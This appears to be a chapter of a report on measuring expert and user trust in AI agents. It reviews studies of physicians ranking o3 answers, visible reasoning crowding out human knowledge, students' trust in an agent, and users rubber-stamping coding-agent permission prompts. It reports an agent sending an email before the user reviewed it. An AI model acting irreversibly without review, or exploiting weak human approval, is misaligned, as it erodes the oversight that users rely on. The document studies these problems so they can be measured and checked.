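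The experts first compared the reasoning of the two versions of o3 and said whose professional competence they would trust. They preferred the version with tools in 265 cases (84%). They separately ranked all three models' answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, and put that version first in only 154 cases (49%). They ranked its answer first in 58% of the cases where they preferred its reasoning, and in one of the 50 cases where they did not. The experts seem to have needed to trust the reasoning before they would adopt an answer, but that trust was not enough on its own.

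At least 155 of the 265 preferred pieces of reasoning ended in a wrong answer, since the version with tools got only 110 of the 315 cases right.

Unlike most studies of trust, this one compared adoption of right and wrong outputs. The table combines its published counts and percentages.

| Version of o3 | Right answers ranked first | Wrong answers ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| With tools | 105 of 110 (95%) | 49 of 205 (24%) |
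| Without tools | 33 of 70 (47%) | 67 of 245 (27%) |

Yan and colleagues conclude that physicians' trust better matches the model's accuracy when they can see it use tools. Nearly all of the improvement is in the first column. Physicians were about equally likely to rank a wrong answer first in either version, and the difference of three or four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Even the first column may overstate the benefit, because the physicians had to rank the answers from first to third. When both versions were right, only one could come first, and the study counts the other as a right answer that the physicians distrusted. When all three models were wrong, one wrong answer still had to come first, even though a physician might have refused to use any of them. The 24% is therefore a poor estimate of how often doctors would act on the agent's mistakes. Asking "would you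 adopt this?" about each answer separately would have avoided both problems.

Yan and colleagues call the ranking "behavioral trust", but the physicians only stated what they would do, and no patient received the treatment. With only three physicians, the results may also reflect their personal preferences.

### When visible reasoning displaces what people know

An expert often knows something that the agent doesn't, such as how a patient looked when she walked in. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested what happens to such knowledge when people can read an AI's reasoning. They paid 752 people online to predict whether job candidates would be hired. Each person decided first alone and then again after seeing the AI's recommendation, and earned a bonus for each correct decision.

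For the first 20 candidates, participants saw the same two ratings as the AI, for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered most to the outcome, and the researchers told them the AI did not have this rating. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendations, while others also saw brief or extensive reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
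|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People in every group used the extra information and followed the AI less once they had it. But the drop was smaller among those who could read the AI's reasoning, and they gained less. Brief reasoning affected agreement nearly as much as extensive reasoning, so shortening an agent's reasons may not solve the problem.

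The gain may be smaller partly for a harmless reason. Chen and colleagues note that reasoning slightly improved accuracy when participants and the AI had the same information, and a group that starts out more accurate has less to gain.

The main results don't include how often people followed wrong advice, but for yes-or-no decisions a reader can work it out from three other figures. As a share of all cases, it is:

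(agreement with the AI − the person's accuracy + the AI's error rate) ÷ 2

If an AI is wrong in 30% of cases, and a person agrees with it in 80% of cases and is right in 80% of cases, the person followed wrong advice in 15% of cases, or half of those where the AI was wrong.

The same formula gives an estimate for this experiment if we assume that the AI was equally accurate in each group and that extensive reasoning raised accuracy by no more than two points before the extra information arrived. With that information, extensive reasoning raised agreement by only 4.4 points, but an estimated 2.8 to 3.8 of those points were agreement with wrong advice, so most of the added trust was misplaced.

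The participants were members of the public applying an artificial hiring formula. Experts may be more confident in what they know, or may be more convinced by reasoning written in their own field's jargon. A panel can test this by giving its experts one relevant fact that the agent did not have and checking whether their grades reflect it. This would complement the test of whether explanations cause false approvals, in which the experts and the agent have the same facts.

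### Trust in one task and not another

People may trust an agent with one task but not another. In *Assistant or Actor?*, by Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), 20 computer science students did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. They rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
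| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected when the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. Even a student who had told it to send the email once it was written thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Checking an assignment had higher stakes than the easy tasks, but the students trusted the agent with it about as much, probably because they could look at the result before submitting. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that trust falls when an action is visible to other people and can't be undone.

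The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may have come from a worse result. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, and trust might not have dropped with a different agent that showed a draft. The students rated what the agent did, and the researchers planted no errors for them to catch, so the study can't show whether the students relied on wrong outputs or whether they trusted the agent with the tasks it did well.

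After the tasks, 14 of the 20 students called the agent more capable than an ordinary chatbot, and 18 called it riskier. A single trust score would have hidden this difference. Similarly, a panel that approves an agent's draft letters has not approved letting it send them. Organisers who want to know whether a panel approves of an agent's work and whether it would let the agent act should ask about each separately, and name the action the agent would take.

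### A panel and routine approval at work

Panel members are paid to examine decisions. They have the case file, and rejecting a decision costs them nothing. Someone who approves an agent's actions at work usually wants to finish a job, and each rejection delays it. The two kinds of approval rate can look alike on paper, but they come from people doing different things. (The agreement rates in the Utah pilot came from physicians reviewing renewals for a running service, so they lie somewhere between the two.)

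Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. It also reports that 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands planted among such prompts, and that they caught fewer as sessions grew longer. Anthropic was explaining why it had replaced most of these prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage, but they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which would normally make people more careful.

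Most requests are safe, as Anthropic itself says, so a high approval rate proves neither care nor carelessness. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous. A careful user who rejects that command and two others that she doesn't need will approve 97%, and so will a careless user who rejects three at random and nearly always lets the dangerous one through. The planted commands are much better evidence, because they directly measure reliance on wrong outputs.

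People may also review some requests more closely than others. The same users rejected the agent's plans far more often than its individual commands. A plan is easier to judge than one command in a long series, and rejecting it early saves work. But users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they read plans more closely.

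A panel's false approval rate therefore probably underestimates how often people will approve an agent's mistakes at work. A hospital that plans to have doctors approve each of an agent's recommendations should plant a few errors during a ward trial, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching patients, and count how many the doctors catch.

Panel members can fall into habits as well. At five minutes a case, each expert on the invented panel would need almost 17 hours to grade 200 decisions. The organisers can check for fatigue by spreading the planted bad decisions evenly through the set and comparing how often experts approve them early and late. They should give each expert the cases in a different order, so that a run of difficult cases at the end doesn't look like fatigue. They can also record how long each rating takes and recheck any grade given within 20 seconds of opening a long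 file, though an experienced doctor may sometimes need no longer than that.
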